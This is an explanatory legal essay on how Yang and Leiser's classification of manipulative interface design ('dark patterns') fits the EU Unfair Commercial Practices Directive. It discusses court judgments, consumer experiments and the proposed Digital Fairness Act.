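# Wen-Ting Yang and Mark Leiser on manipulative design under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

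## The directive and the "dark patterns" label before the article, 2005 to 2022

Legal scholars Wen-Ting Yang and Mark Leiser have written on dark patterns, which are interface or system designs that lead users into choices they would not otherwise have made. Their article *Illuminating Manipulative Design* (2023) sorts seventeen common dark patterns under two main headings, information asymmetry and free choice repression, using the concepts of the EU's general law on unfair business conduct towards consumers. The first version of the article dates from November 2022.

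### How the directive tests a practice

That law is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD. EU member states had to write the directive into national law and apply it by December 2007. It replaced widely differing national rules with a single prohibition of unfair commercial practices. A "commercial practice" is almost anything a trader does in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, before, during or after the sale. Advertisements, checkout pages and cancellation menus all count.

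A lawyer works through the directive in a fixed order, which the Danish legal scholar Jan Trzaskowski sets out in *Manipulation by Design* (2024). The first step is Annex I, a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The 2005 text has thirty-one, and later amendments have changed the list. Number 7 is falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time, to get an immediate decision. Number 20 is calling a product free when the consumer has to pay more than unavoidable costs such as delivery. If a trader has done one of these things, nobody has to show that it swayed any consumer. But the entries are narrow, and only a revision of the directive can add to them. Much of the original list concerns older sales methods, such as doorstep visits and unwanted faxes.

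Where no entry fits, the next test is whether the practice is misleading or aggressive. Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it contains false information or if its presentation deceives, even when every fact is correct. Article 7 adds the omission of material information, meaning what the consumer needs for an informed decision. Hiding that information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as omission. When a trader invites people to buy at a stated price, the material information includes taxes and delivery charges, so a web shop that reveals its fees only on the last page may be disclosing them too late.

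Under Articles 8 and 9, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice or conduct. Undue influence means using a position of power to apply pressure, even without physical force or the threat of it, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Article 9 lists factors that a court should weigh, and two of them fit software rather well: the persistence of a practice, and any onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barrier that a trader imposes on a customer who wants to end a contract or switch to another trader.

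Article 5, the general clause, covers practices that are neither misleading nor aggressive. A court must find both that the practice breaches professional diligence and that it materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour or is likely to. Professional diligence is the standard of skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect of a trader, measured by honest market practice or good faith in that line of business. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so causes a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. Trzaskowski explains that a court that has already found a practice misleading or aggressive needs to establish only the effect on the decision, not a breach of professional diligence.

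Every test for unfairness in the directive except the blacklist depends on a practice's actual or likely effect on a transactional decision, which is a consumer's decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay, keep a product or use a contractual right. Deciding to do nothing also counts, so someone who gives up halfway through a long cancellation process and keeps paying has taken a transactional decision. Courts judge the effect by the likely reaction of the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect.

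This requirement keeps ordinary salesmanship lawful. The directive's preamble expressly allows product placement, brand differentiation and incentives that influence people without impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The directive does not cover a design that irritates people but has no bearing on any economic choice. The requirement also makes interface cases harder to argue, because the court has to compare the actual page with a more neutral one that the trader may never have built. The word "likely" makes this much easier, and Article 11 lets courts stop a practice without proof of actual loss.

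### The label and its taxonomies

The directive's 2005 text does not mention interface design. The term "dark patterns" came from Harry Brignull, a user experience designer who launched the website darkpatterns.org in 2010 and described them as tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to". His first list had twelve types, including confirmshaming, where the button for declining an offer is worded to make the user feel guilty for pressing it.

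Researchers then listed the dark patterns in their own areas, with seven types for video games, seven for privacy, and eight for systems that react to where a person is standing. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021) trace this history in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues rebuilt Brignull's scheme from examples people had posted on Twitter.

The best-known attempt to count dark patterns came a year later, from Arunesh Mathur and six colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Chicago. Brignull describes it in *Introducing the Mathur et al. taxonomy*, a chapter on the website Deceptive Patterns. The team used machine learning to help search about 53,000 product pages from 11,000 shopping sites, found 1,818 instances, and sorted them into seven categories. "Sneaking" includes products added to the basket without consent and charges that appear just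 before payment. "Urgency" includes countdown timers and vaguer messages that a deal will end soon. "Obstruction" covers only services that are easy to join and hard to cancel. Brignull prefers this taxonomy for his work as an expert witness, but he warns against expecting too much of any such list, because designers try whatever works and mix their tricks freely.

Courts face a more basic problem, because these categories group designs by how they look or work, while a court has to find that a rule was breached. For example, the 2019 definition of a countdown timer is a timer indicating that a deal or discount will expire. That covers both a clock running down to a real deadline and one that restarts whenever the page reloads. The directive treats the two differently. The clock that restarts comes close to number 7 on the blacklist, while the one with a real deadline has to be assessed under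 the later tests and may well pass them.

Brignull and the directive use "bait and switch" for different practices. Brignull's term describes a page where the user sets out to do one thing and something else, unwanted, happens. In the directive, number 6 of Annex I covers a trader who offers a product at a stated price and then, in order to promote a different product, refuses to show it, refuses to take orders for it or deliver it in reasonable time, or demonstrates a defective sample. A pop-up whose close button starts a download would fit Brignull's definition but not the directive's.

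Trzaskowski argues that the "dark patterns" label helps people find and discuss problematic designs, but that its definitions cannot by themselves separate lawful persuasion from unlawful manipulation. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar found nineteen definitions in a collection of twenty academic papers and various bills, statutes and regulators' reports. Nine did not describe the interface's characteristics, four gave no mechanism by which it affects users, and ten mentioned neither benefit to the business nor harm to the user. One well-known definition required deception, while another included it as one of several options. The three researchers concluded that the field had a family of related concerns rather than a single one. They identified two themes, designs that alter the user's set of choices and designs that manipulate the flow of information to the user. Yang and Leiser's two headings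 follow much the same division.

The label and the law differ most clearly on intent. Eight of the nineteen definitions require the designer to have acted on purpose. Some practitioners still define the term this way. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), treats a certain level of intent as part of what a dark pattern is and calls it difficult to prove. A claimant under the UCPD mostly avoids that difficulty because the directive sets an objective standard, and Article 11 allows an order against a trader without proof of intention or negligence. A few entries in the blacklist, including bait and switch, do depend on what the trader was trying to achieve.

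### From privacy law to consumer law

Early legal work on dark patterns focused mostly on privacy and data protection rather than the directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, so a cookie banner with a bright "accept" button and a refusal option hidden two menus down was an obvious target. Data protection authorities took up the subject, and one group of researchers even defined dark patterns as nudges towards consent to data processing. Yang and Leiser present their article partly as a correction to this emphasis.

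Leiser had already made this point in *Dark Patterns* (2021), where he and Mireille Caruana went through the EU's consumer statutes one by one and argued that they offered more than lawyers had so far used. In their view, fairness is a broader idea in consumer law than in data protection law, and consumer law has worked-out tests for it, such as those of Article 5. The GDPR lets member states decide whether advocacy groups can complain without a mandate from the person affected, while the consumer directives, on Leiser and Caruana's reading, require that consumer organisations be able to bring cases. The two also found more remedies in consumer law.

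Leiser and Caruana argue that personal data has economic value, even when users share it with a free app rather than buy something, and that authorities have already recognised this. In their strongest example, Italy's competition and consumer authority held that Facebook had exerted undue influence on its users by pre-selecting the broadest possible consent to data sharing with other websites and apps, and by restricting what users could do if they tried to limit it. This made the default setting an aggressive practice, and the case ended with a fine of 10 million euros. In 2012, Latvia's consumer authority had already found pre-ticked boxes on an airline's website aggressive and contrary to professional diligence. These national decisions do not bind courts in other member states, but they show that the directive's 2005 wording can cover a checkbox.

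For other designs, Leiser and Caruana argue from the directive's text. Repeated prompts to switch on location services look to them like the "persistence" of Article 9, and a subscription that is hard to cancel looks like one of its disproportionate barriers. Both readings are plausible. But Leiser and Caruana go too far when they describe Article 8 as an outright prohibition on several dark-pattern techniques, because only Annex I prohibits practices outright. Article 8 requires proof of harassment, coercion or undue influence, a significant impairment of choice, and an effect on a transactional decision, as they explain a few lines later. They are more cautious about disclosure rules, conceding that a trader can supply every required fact and still arrange the information so that people miss it.

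Not everyone ranks the two bodies of law as they do. Trzaskowski considers data protection law the tighter and more robust framework for its own aims, and points out that the UCPD has no comparable requirements of legitimacy, accountability and security. Leiser later argued, in the chapter *'Dark patterns'*, for combining the strengths of both, because he found the GDPR's notion of fairness too unclear to suffice alone and consumer law's far more developed.

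On 17 December 2021 the European Commission adopted new guidance on the UCPD, replacing a 2016 document. The guidance treats dark patterns as covered by the directive and gives them their own section. In a passage quoted in *What is a dark pattern* (2022), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission describes them as a type of malicious nudging, generally built into digital interfaces. It also says traders should take appropriate measures so that their interfaces do not distort consumers' transactional decisions. The directive covers any unfair practice within its scope "regardless of their classification", in wording quoted by Osborne Clarke, so a design's label does not affect whether the directive applies.

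Under the guidance, as summarised by the law firm Wiggin (2022), visually obscured information, trick questions and ambiguous language may be misleading or aggressive, even without intent. Leaving a subscription should also be as easy as joining. The guidance is not binding, so a national judge can interpret Article 9 differently, and it did not create a new offence for dark patterns.

In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, whose Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. But the ban does not apply to practices already covered by the UCPD or the GDPR, so the 2005 directive still governed manipulative design in most dealings between businesses and consumers. Taylor Wessing thought that many dark patterns, if they should be regulated at all, were already illegal under the directive.

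It is hard to tell how many dark patterns break the directive. A behavioural study for the Commission, published in May 2022, found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps, according to Commission slides on the website of the Dutch consumer authority (ACM, 2023). The study's experiments also found effects on consumers' decisions, which is the sort of evidence the directive's tests call for. But the 97% includes any website or app with a design that fits the label, lawful or not, so it cannot be read as a rate of lawbreaking. It would include a website with an honest countdown timer if the researchers defined timers as Mathur's team had.

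## The article's classification: information asymmetry and free choice repression, 2022 to 2023

Yang and Leiser began by critically analysing three respected taxonomies from earlier research, which they used to examine how far the UCPD protects consumers.

The two main headings of Yang and Leiser's classification divide into four groups and eight sub-groups. Baumeister, Park and colleagues (2024) adopted the scheme in *Patterns in the Dark*, a report to the Australian government. The University of South Australia team had collected 157 dark patterns from nineteen earlier typologies and wanted to sort them by their effect on users rather than by their appearance. *Patterns in the Dark* credits the scheme to Leiser alone, though it cites the joint article. The definitions below come from that article, but the Australian team chose where each example belongs.

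| Heading | Group | Sub-group | What the trader does | Example, as Baumeister and colleagues sort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetry | Active misleading actions | Misleading information | Gives false, confusing or exaggerated information | Fake scarcity: a false claim that stock is low |
| Information asymmetry | Active misleading actions | Misleading presentation | Presents information in a misleading way | Trick question: confusing wording beside a checkbox |
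| Information asymmetry | Passive misleading omissions | Hiding information | Leaves out necessary information | Intermediate currency: virtual coins that obscure the price in real money |
| Information asymmetry | Passive misleading omissions | Delaying provision | Gives information late | Hidden costs: fees that appear at the checkout |
| Free choice repression | Undesirable imposition | Pressure imposing | Puts burdens or pressure on users | Confirmshaming |
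| Free choice repression | Undesirable imposition | Forced acceptance | Gets consumers to accept or keep something unwanted | Sneak into basket: products the user did not add |
| Free choice repression | Undesirable restriction | Restricting specific users | Makes functions unavailable or difficult for certain groups | Pressure to receive marketing: no service without an email address |
| Free choice repression | Undesirable restriction | Restricting specific actions | Puts obstacles in the way of an action for all users | Roach motel: a subscription that is hard to leave |

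The groups under information asymmetry match the directive closely, since Articles 6 and 7 deal with misleading actions and misleading omissions. The groups under free choice repression match it less closely. Article 8 covers harassment, coercion and undue influence, whereas Yang and Leiser distinguish between imposing something on consumers and restricting what they can do. Designers will probably find Yang and Leiser's distinction easier to apply, but a claimant who shows that a website restricts cancellation must still show that the restriction is aggressive as the directive defines it.

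Some of the boundaries are hard to apply. The Australian team's two examples of restricting specific users are a card company that emails a customer about her unspent credit and a shop that demands an email address from everyone who registers. Neither restricts a particular group. A better example would be a service that offers online cancellation only to customers in places where the law requires it.

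The team also classifies infinite scrolling, where new content keeps loading as the user moves down the page, as delayed information. *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* (2024) instead treats designs that capture and hold users' attention as undue influence, and adds that the general clause in Article 5 should prohibit them in any event. Undue influence seems closer to what people actually complain about, which is that they cannot stop scrolling.

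### Information asymmetry and misleading practices

To prove a misleading practice, a claimant must identify what is false or hidden, show that it concerns something the directive protects, and name a decision it is likely to change.

A shop that displays "only 2 left" while its warehouse is full makes a false statement about availability, one of the product characteristics listed in Article 6. The likely effect is that people buy at once instead of comparing prices elsewhere. The case is harder when the statement is true, as when a booking website has one room left to sell but the hotel itself has thirty. Under Article 6, the claimant would argue that the message is still deceptive because the average consumer takes it to mean the hotel is nearly full. The blacklist is of limited help, because number 7 concerns false time limits rather than false stock levels. Hungary's competition authority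 nonetheless fined Booking.com 7 million euros for pressure selling, according to Shyshka (2023), in *Unfair Design Practices and "Threat Flag" System as an Alternative Approach*.

A claim about hidden costs doesn't require proof of a false statement. Suppose a ticket site advertises a seat at 40 euros and adds a 9 euro service fee on the last page. The claim under Article 7 is that the site disclosed part of the price too late. The buyer relied on the 40 euro figure to choose this site over a rival that openly charges 45 euros, though the site will reply that every buyer saw the full 49 euros before paying. In Trento Sviluppo (2013), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a decision to enter a shop counts as a transactional decision. By the same reasoning, so does the buyer's choice of site.

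Disguised advertising also comes under Article 7 because it hides the fact that someone paid for the content. A trader must identify the commercial intent of a practice unless the context already makes it apparent. Where a trader pays for promotion in a publication's editorial pages and does not make that clear, number 11 of the blacklist applies and the claimant need not show any effect on a decision. Baumeister and colleagues nevertheless put disguised advertisements under forced acceptance, presumably because the user ends up looking at something unwanted. A claimant would do better to start with the missing label, which is much easier to prove than pressure from the trader.

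Presenting information badly can be hard to distinguish from hiding it. One of the Australian team's examples is a screen in Tesla's app that offers a 4,000 dollar driving upgrade, with a faint notice that upgrades are not refundable. The team classes this as misleading presentation, an active practice. Article 7 fits better, because the complaint is that the notice is unclear. A claimant can plead both Article 6 and Article 7, so the choice may not decide the case, but it can affect the defence. Under Article 7 the court has to take account of any limits of space in the medium, so a company selling through a phone app can cite the size of the screen.

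### Free choice repression and aggressive practices

A stricter test applies to the patterns under free choice repression. Undue influence, the form of aggression that fits software best, requires both power over the consumer and pressure. In *Study on Digital Fairness in Online Retail*, available on the website of the trade body EuroCommerce, Kuehling and Sauerborn (2024) examine how significant the influence is and whether an alternative action exists as separate points under Article 8.

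A trader's power over a consumer depends on their relationship. A web shop has little power over a first-time visitor, who can go elsewhere. A storage service that holds a customer's card details and ten years of her photographs has far more. The argument is therefore usually stronger against obstructed cancellation than against forced action such as having to register before browsing.

Two judgments of the Court of Justice partly show where the limits lie. In Wind Tre (2018), the Italian competition authority had fined two phone companies for selling SIM cards on which voicemail and internet services were already active. The companies charged for these services unless customers asked to have them switched off, and had not adequately informed customers about the services or their cost. The Court held that this could be inertia selling, or demanding payment for products the consumer did not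 ask for, which number 29 of the blacklist prohibits. It reasoned that asking for a service has to be a free choice, which requires clear and adequate information from the trader, and that the option of switching the services off later made no difference.

The judgment supports Yang and Leiser's view that a trader restricts free choice by sneaking products into a basket, which they classify as forced acceptance. It also weakens their division between information asymmetry and free choice repression, since the customers' choice was unfree only because they lacked information. Treating a pre-ticked extra with a clearly displayed price as a restriction on free choice would need a different argument.

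Orange Polska (2019) concerned pressure more directly. The Polish phone company let customers order a contract online or by telephone, then sent a courier with the papers, and the customer had to decide whether to sign while the courier waited. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself, provided the customer had been able to read the terms beforehand. It would become aggressive if the courier put pressure on the customer, for example by warning that any delay would mean worse terms, or by saying that the courier would get a bad assessment from a superior if the customer didn't sign. Influence can be undue even if no other law forbids it, but it must involve actively forcing the consumer's will.

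The judgment has mixed implications for interfaces. Time pressure from a waiting courier was not enough, so a countdown timer showing a real deadline looks fairly safe. But the courier's remark about the bad assessment appeals to guilt, much as confirmshaming does. Baumeister and colleagues reproduce a notification request from a medical supplies company whose refusal option reads "no, I prefer to bleed to death". Still, a person standing at the door is harder to refuse than a button, and a court could well find that one silly line does not significantly impair anyone's freedom.

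Article 9 lists the factors that a court should weigh:

- **Timing, location, nature and persistence.** A single request to turn on notifications is unlikely to matter. One that returns every day and offers only "yes" and "later" starts to look persistent. Number 26 of the blacklist also prohibits persistent and unwanted solicitations by email or other remote media, but it is debatable whether that includes pop-ups inside an app the user chose to open.
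- **Threatening or abusive language or behaviour.** Most confirmshaming is too mild to count.
- **Exploiting misfortune.** This factor is narrow. The trader must know of a specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, and exploit it. An airline app that pushes expensive extras at passengers stranded overnight might qualify, while ordinary impatience would not.
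- **Onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers.** These can concern any right under the contract, not only cancelling or switching.
- **Threats of action that the trader cannot legally take.** An example would be a warning that cancelling will bring in debt collectors when the customer owes nothing.

The factor on barriers fits dark patterns best. In a baseball-streaming example from Baumeister and colleagues, a customer who tries to cancel reaches a page with buttons marked "Cancel" and "Back", and both leave the subscription running. A barrier is not obviously pressure in the sense of Orange Polska, because a misleading button does not force anybody's will and may only leave people stuck. The better reading is that pressure can consist of the time and effort that a trader adds to leaving, because otherwise there would be little reason for Article 9 to mention barriers. Shyshka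 notes that Amazon agreed in 2022 to make its Prime membership easier to cancel in the EU, but a company's commitment does not show how a court should interpret Article 9.

### A free trial under both headings

Suppose a fitness app offers "30 days free". The sign-up page has one large button, and the renewal price of 60 euros a year appears only behind a link marked "terms". A month later the company charges the customer's card. When she tries to cancel, she has to go through five screens, give a reason, refuse two discounts and then phone an office that opens only on weekday mornings.

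The sign-up page belongs under information asymmetry. The company hid the renewal price, which is material because it is what the customer will pay. This affected her decision to hand over her card details and, later, her failure to cancel in time. Article 7 fits this well. If the page had also promised "no commitment", it would have made a false statement about the terms, and Article 6 would apply too. Her lawyer might also rely on Wind Tre to argue that she never asked for the paid year because nobody had told her its price. That argument is weaker here than it was for the SIM cards, because she chose to sign up for the app and could have opened the link.

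The cancellation process belongs under free choice repression. The company controls the only way to cancel and still holds her card details, which gives it power over her. Every screen adds time and effort, which looks disproportionate next to a sign-up that took one button. If she gives up, she has decided to keep paying. The court would still have to find that the process significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and five quick screens might not be enough, but the phone line makes the case much stronger.

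Fixing one problem would not fix the other. If the company showed the price clearly at sign-up, she would still have to call to cancel. If it offered one-click cancellation but kept the price hidden, many customers would not know they had anything to cancel.

The headings overlap when the obstacle is itself false information. If the app tells her that she can cancel only by phone, when the contract also allows email, Article 6 covers the false statement about her rights and Article 9 covers the barrier it creates. The same is true of the two baseball-streaming buttons. It is safer to treat Yang and Leiser's headings as two complaints a claimant can make about one design than as separate categories of design.

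### Two rival classifications

In their working draft *Better call your lawyer*, Esposito and Isola use no intermediate headings and sort dark patterns directly into five categories from the directive: misleading action, misleading omission, harassment, undue influence and coercion. A pattern can be both misleading and aggressive.

They base the proposal on a systematic literature review. They searched Scopus in April 2024 and found 440 papers, of which 72 remained after they filtered by subject, removed duplicates and applied their selection criteria. Of these, 62 defined dark patterns by their design features, 17 as commercial practices and 6 in psychological terms, with some papers in more than one group. EU legal scholars agreed almost unanimously that dark patterns are unfair commercial practices.

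That agreement does not fully support Esposito and Isola's argument, because scholars can agree that the UCPD applies to dark patterns without thinking that its categories are the best way to sort them. Esposito and Isola's review also left out papers they could not access, including some that were not open access, so "almost unanimously" describes only the literature they could read.

Yang and Leiser's practical argument is better. An enforcer who classifies a design as undue influence already knows which rule to plead, while one who classifies it as "undesirable imposition" must first work out which rule applies. They also reject the widespread view that every dark pattern exploits a mental shortcut (a heuristic) or the error it produces (a bias). They are surely right, since an undisclosed fee would mislead even a perfectly rational buyer.

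The five categories have drawbacks too. The directive does not define harassment and says little about coercion, so lawyers could spend a lot of effort deciding which of the three aggressive categories a design belongs to. Their answer would often make no difference, because Article 8 applies the same test to all three. Yang and Leiser avoid this problem by using a single heading. The five categories also leave out designs that breach only the general clause. The article about addictive design, which Esposito also worked on, relies on that clause as a fallback.

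In *Regulating Dark Patterns*, Brenncke (2023) classifies dark patterns by how they violate consumers' autonomy, rather than starting from the statute. On this view, they fall between persuasion and outright coercion or deception. This approach can explain what is wrong with designs that the directive's categories handle badly. For example, a pale grey refusal button contains no false statement and forces nobody to do anything, but people may overlook it and accept something they would otherwise have refused. The classification is also not tied to EU law, so a regulator in Australia or the United States could use it.

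The drawback is that no court can fine a company for violating autonomy as such, so somebody has to connect each violation to a legal rule. The UCPD gives limited help because, as Brenncke points out, its text, recitals and legislative materials mention neither dark patterns nor the exploitation of behavioural biases. A judge faced with the pale grey button would have to decide from general wording whether exploiting inattention counts as misleading the consumer, as pressure, or only as a breach of professional diligence.

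## The average-consumer test and proposals for reform, 2022 to 2026

A claim outside the blacklist usually depends on how the average consumer would react, whichever classification a lawyer uses. The Court of Justice set out the standard description of that consumer in Gut Springenheide (1998). A German company had sold eggs in packs marked "six-grain", although the six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed. The German court asked whether it should consider the expectations of real buyers or of an imagined one. The Court of Justice chose the presumed expectations of a consumer who is reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect. Judges could normally work these out for themselves, but they could order a survey or an expert report if they found the question difficult.

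Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace the idea of the average consumer to the Cassis de Dijon judgment of 1979, in which the Court preferred informing consumers to banning traders' practices. Consumers who read labels need fewer bans, so the benchmark began partly as a way to limit consumer protection. The 2005 directive then made it the standard for protecting consumers.

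Under recital 18 of the directive, courts also take account of social, cultural and linguistic factors. Judges have to decide for themselves what the typical reaction would be, because the test is not statistical. When a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the court considers the average member of that group. If a game sells virtual coins to ten-year-olds, for example, the court considers how a typical ten-year-old would react.

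Article 5(3) protects vulnerable consumers even when the trader was not targeting them. It applies if a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. The trader must also have been in a position to foresee this. An email about a fake prize that goes to everybody but fools only people with dementia would qualify. Most dark patterns would not, because they sometimes work on many different kinds of people. Someone who presses the wrong button because she is tired does not belong to an identifiable group, and she may no longer be vulnerable the next morning.

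Critics have long objected that the benchmark takes too little account of predictable errors in people's thinking. If a court assumes that an observant consumer reads the pale grey text and finds the refusal option two menus down, it will conclude that the design had no effect on her, and the trader will win however many real customers were affected. The objection matters most for designs that show everything on the screen but rely on people missing it or giving up. It matters less for a false claim such as "only 2 left", which even an attentive customer can't check because she can't see the warehouse.

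### What experiments show about attentive users

Luguri and Strahilevitz published the best-known evidence that such designs work in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They surveyed nearly 2,000 US adults about privacy and then offered them a data protection plan that would later cost a monthly fee. One group simply chose between accepting and declining. A second saw mild dark patterns, including a "recommended" label on the accept button and extra screens for anyone who wanted to refuse. A third saw an aggressive version, with more screens and a confusingly worded question. About 11% signed up when the choice was plain, 26% with the mild patterns and 42% with the aggressive ones.

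These figures bear directly on the directive's test of whether a practice causes a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. Of every 26 people who accepted the mild version, about 15 would have refused the plain one. But most people refused even the aggressive version, so a judge who took "average" to mean "most people" might conclude that the average consumer resists. Recital 18 rules out that reading, but it also prevents a claimant from winning on percentages alone.

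Only the aggressive version provoked a backlash among participants, so a trader who wants to keep customers has good reason to choose the mild one. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version. Article 5(3) does not mention education, so a court would have to stretch its term "credulity" to cover a lack of education.

In a second experiment, with nearly 4,000 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Messages telling people to act immediately did not increase sales, which makes the Court's tolerance of time pressure in Orange Polska look less harmful. The experiments were surveys about one kind of product, though, and people may be more careful when shopping for themselves.

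Being alert protects consumers less than the average-consumer test implies. Gray (2023) cites a 2021 study by Kerstin Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues, who found that people generally know manipulative designs can influence them but that knowing this does not enable them to resist. Strahilevitz later ran a stricter test with Matthew Kugler and others, in which participants were told to protect their privacy as fully as they could in the settings of a video-streaming website. Several common dark patterns still led them to give up information, even though people actively trying to protect their privacy are about as circumspect as the law could reasonably require.

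### Compass Banca

The Court of Justice dealt with this criticism in November 2024, in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca. The bank had offered people seeking a personal loan an insurance policy, partly against risks unrelated to the loan. Customers signed both contracts at the same time. The insurance was optional, but Italy's competition authority found that customers widely saw the loan and the insurance as a single offer. It called this "framing" and asked the bank to leave seven days between the signatures. The authority considered the bank's alternative commitments insufficient and in 2019 fined it 4.7 million euros for an aggressive practice.

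On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court whether the average consumer was still *homo economicus*, economic theory's perfectly rational actor, or whether the law should recognise bounded rationality, the finding that people often make seemingly irrational decisions. The Court used neither term in its answer. It held that "reasonably well-informed" refers to what any consumer can be presumed to know, not to facts about the particular transaction. *Who is the average consumer?* (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2024) interprets this to mean that consumers do not have to look for information that the trader must provide.

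The Court also held that a reasonably observant and circumspect person can have cognitive biases. It cited its earlier judgments accepting that people pay more attention to some goods than to others, and that a trader who gives all the required facts can still mislead by stressing some of them too heavily. But it declined to presume that a practice distorts behaviour just because it might trigger a bias. It must be "duly established" that, in the specific situation, the practice affects a reasonably observant person enough to materially distort their behaviour.

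The rest of the judgment was less helpful to the Italian authority. The Court found that framing is not on the blacklist and does not in itself involve pressure, so it is not inherently aggressive. It could still be misleading if it led customers to believe they had to buy the insurance to get the loan. The Court left that question to the Italian judges, and noted that loan applicants are normally in need, that the contracts were complex and that customers had little time. In Yang and Leiser's terms, the Court moved the case from free choice repression towards information asymmetry. Similarly, if a website preselects its most expensive tariff, customers may well keep it out of inertia, but that alone does not make the default aggressive.

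An authority that has found a trader's practice unfair may order that trader to introduce a cooling-off period, unless a milder measure would work equally well. It may not impose one on traders generally as a precaution. By the same logic, an authority could probably order a particular website to add a confirmation page after proving that the site's practice is unfair.

Scholars disagree about how much the judgment changed. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, says it allows courts to define the average consumer differently, as someone with limitations. Hinrichs and De Hert call it a very cautious adaptation with a rather high threshold, and expect national courts to disagree about when someone has "duly established" a distortion. They also note that the Court did not respond to the suggestion that consumers need greater protection in modern markets. Luzak (2025),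 in *European "consumer" notion*, was reassured that practices which mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer" remain lawful.

The commentary in Recent developments in European Consumer Law also objects to the behavioural critics' argument. Biases are not the only influence on a choice, and the Court's remarks about need and complexity concern the borrower's situation rather than her psychology. On this view, how careful the law should expect people to be is a question about how much protection they deserve, which no experiment can settle. That seems right, but experiments can still show whether a particular design changed what people did, which a claimant now has to prove.

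Traders often have the best evidence of how a design affects consumers. Luguri and Strahilevitz suggest that dark patterns are spreading because companies have found them profitable in A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different users. They argue that similar tests could identify the designs that ought to be unlawful. A company that compared a clear refusal button with a pale grey one, and kept the grey one because more people accepted, has measured the effect that Compass Banca requires. An authority may be able to obtain those results, but a consumer group usually has to run its own experiment.

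### Recommendations from 2022

Yang and Leiser ended their article with policy recommendations for regulating commercial dark patterns. In the year of their preprint, the European consumer organisation BEUC called for a new benchmark to replace the average-consumer test, which assumes a confident, attentive shopper. It also wanted an easier burden of proof for claimants, a duty on traders to make their interfaces fair by design, and additions to the blacklist.

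After Compass Banca, shifting the burden of proof is probably the most useful of these proposals. Article 12 of the directive already lets courts require traders to back up factual claims, which helps with a low-stock warning but not with a grey button, which contains no factual claim. If a trader had to show that its design did not distort choices, its A/B test results would come out. A new consumer benchmark would be more ambitious and harder to apply, because judges could no longer assume a careful consumer and would have to decide how careless a person the law should protect. Blacklisting a design avoids the need to prove distortion or set a benchmark, but it only works for designs that somebody has already described.

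### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

The ban on manipulative interfaces in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act protects all "recipients of the service", so it does not rely on the average-consumer test. It also does not require anyone to identify a transactional decision. But it applies only to online platforms, which excludes shops that sell only their own goods, and its scope also depends on how courts read the exception for practices "covered" by the UCPD.

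The word "covered" could mean two things. If the UCPD covers every commercial practice aimed at consumers, lawful or not, Article 25 applies to little beyond cases such as a marketplace that manipulates the businesses selling on it. If the UCPD covers only the practices it prohibits, Article 25 could also apply to a platform design that would not sway the average consumer. The first reading fits the wording better, since a law can cover a practice and permit it, but it makes the newer ban surprisingly narrow.

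Jakubek (2026), in *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, lists this boundary as a source of uncertainty in the current rules and calls the Court's recent shifts consequential but equally ambiguous. Jakubek argues that the uncertainty harms both businesses and consumers. No interface is neutral, so businesses need to know which kinds of steering are lawful, and consumers are left exposed until this is clear.

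### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission reviewed the UCPD and two other consumer directives in October 2024. It concluded that they were still relevant and necessary but had gaps. On 11 November 2026 it proposed to replace the UCPD with a regulation, which would apply in every member state without national implementing laws. According to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the existing blacklist would carry over. The average-consumer test would presumably carry over too.

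The proposal deals with the weaknesses of the benchmark mainly by adding rules beside it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the main ones:

- **A general ban.** Article 10 would prohibit any trader, not just a platform, from running an interface "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour.
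- **A longer blacklist.** A new part of Annex I would list deceptive designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without a full revision of the law.
- **Automatic unfairness.** Any breach of the new digital chapter would count as unfair, with no separate test under the general clause.
- **Wider vulnerability.** Article 5(3) would refer to disability, age, credulity, or any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

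The new blacklist is the surest way to avoid the average-consumer test. Under the general ban, a court would still have to decide how a design is likely to affect people, and the old argument about how attentive they are could return. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the plan would ban false claims that a product is almost sold out, which number 7 of the present list does not mention. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the Commission's power to update the list but want that power to cover the whole blacklist, since unfair practices also happen offline.

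The new wording on vulnerability might have helped the borrowers in Compass Banca, because their need for money was a circumstance rather than a personal trait. It would be less help to someone who is tired at midnight, because tiredness is hardly a grave circumstance.

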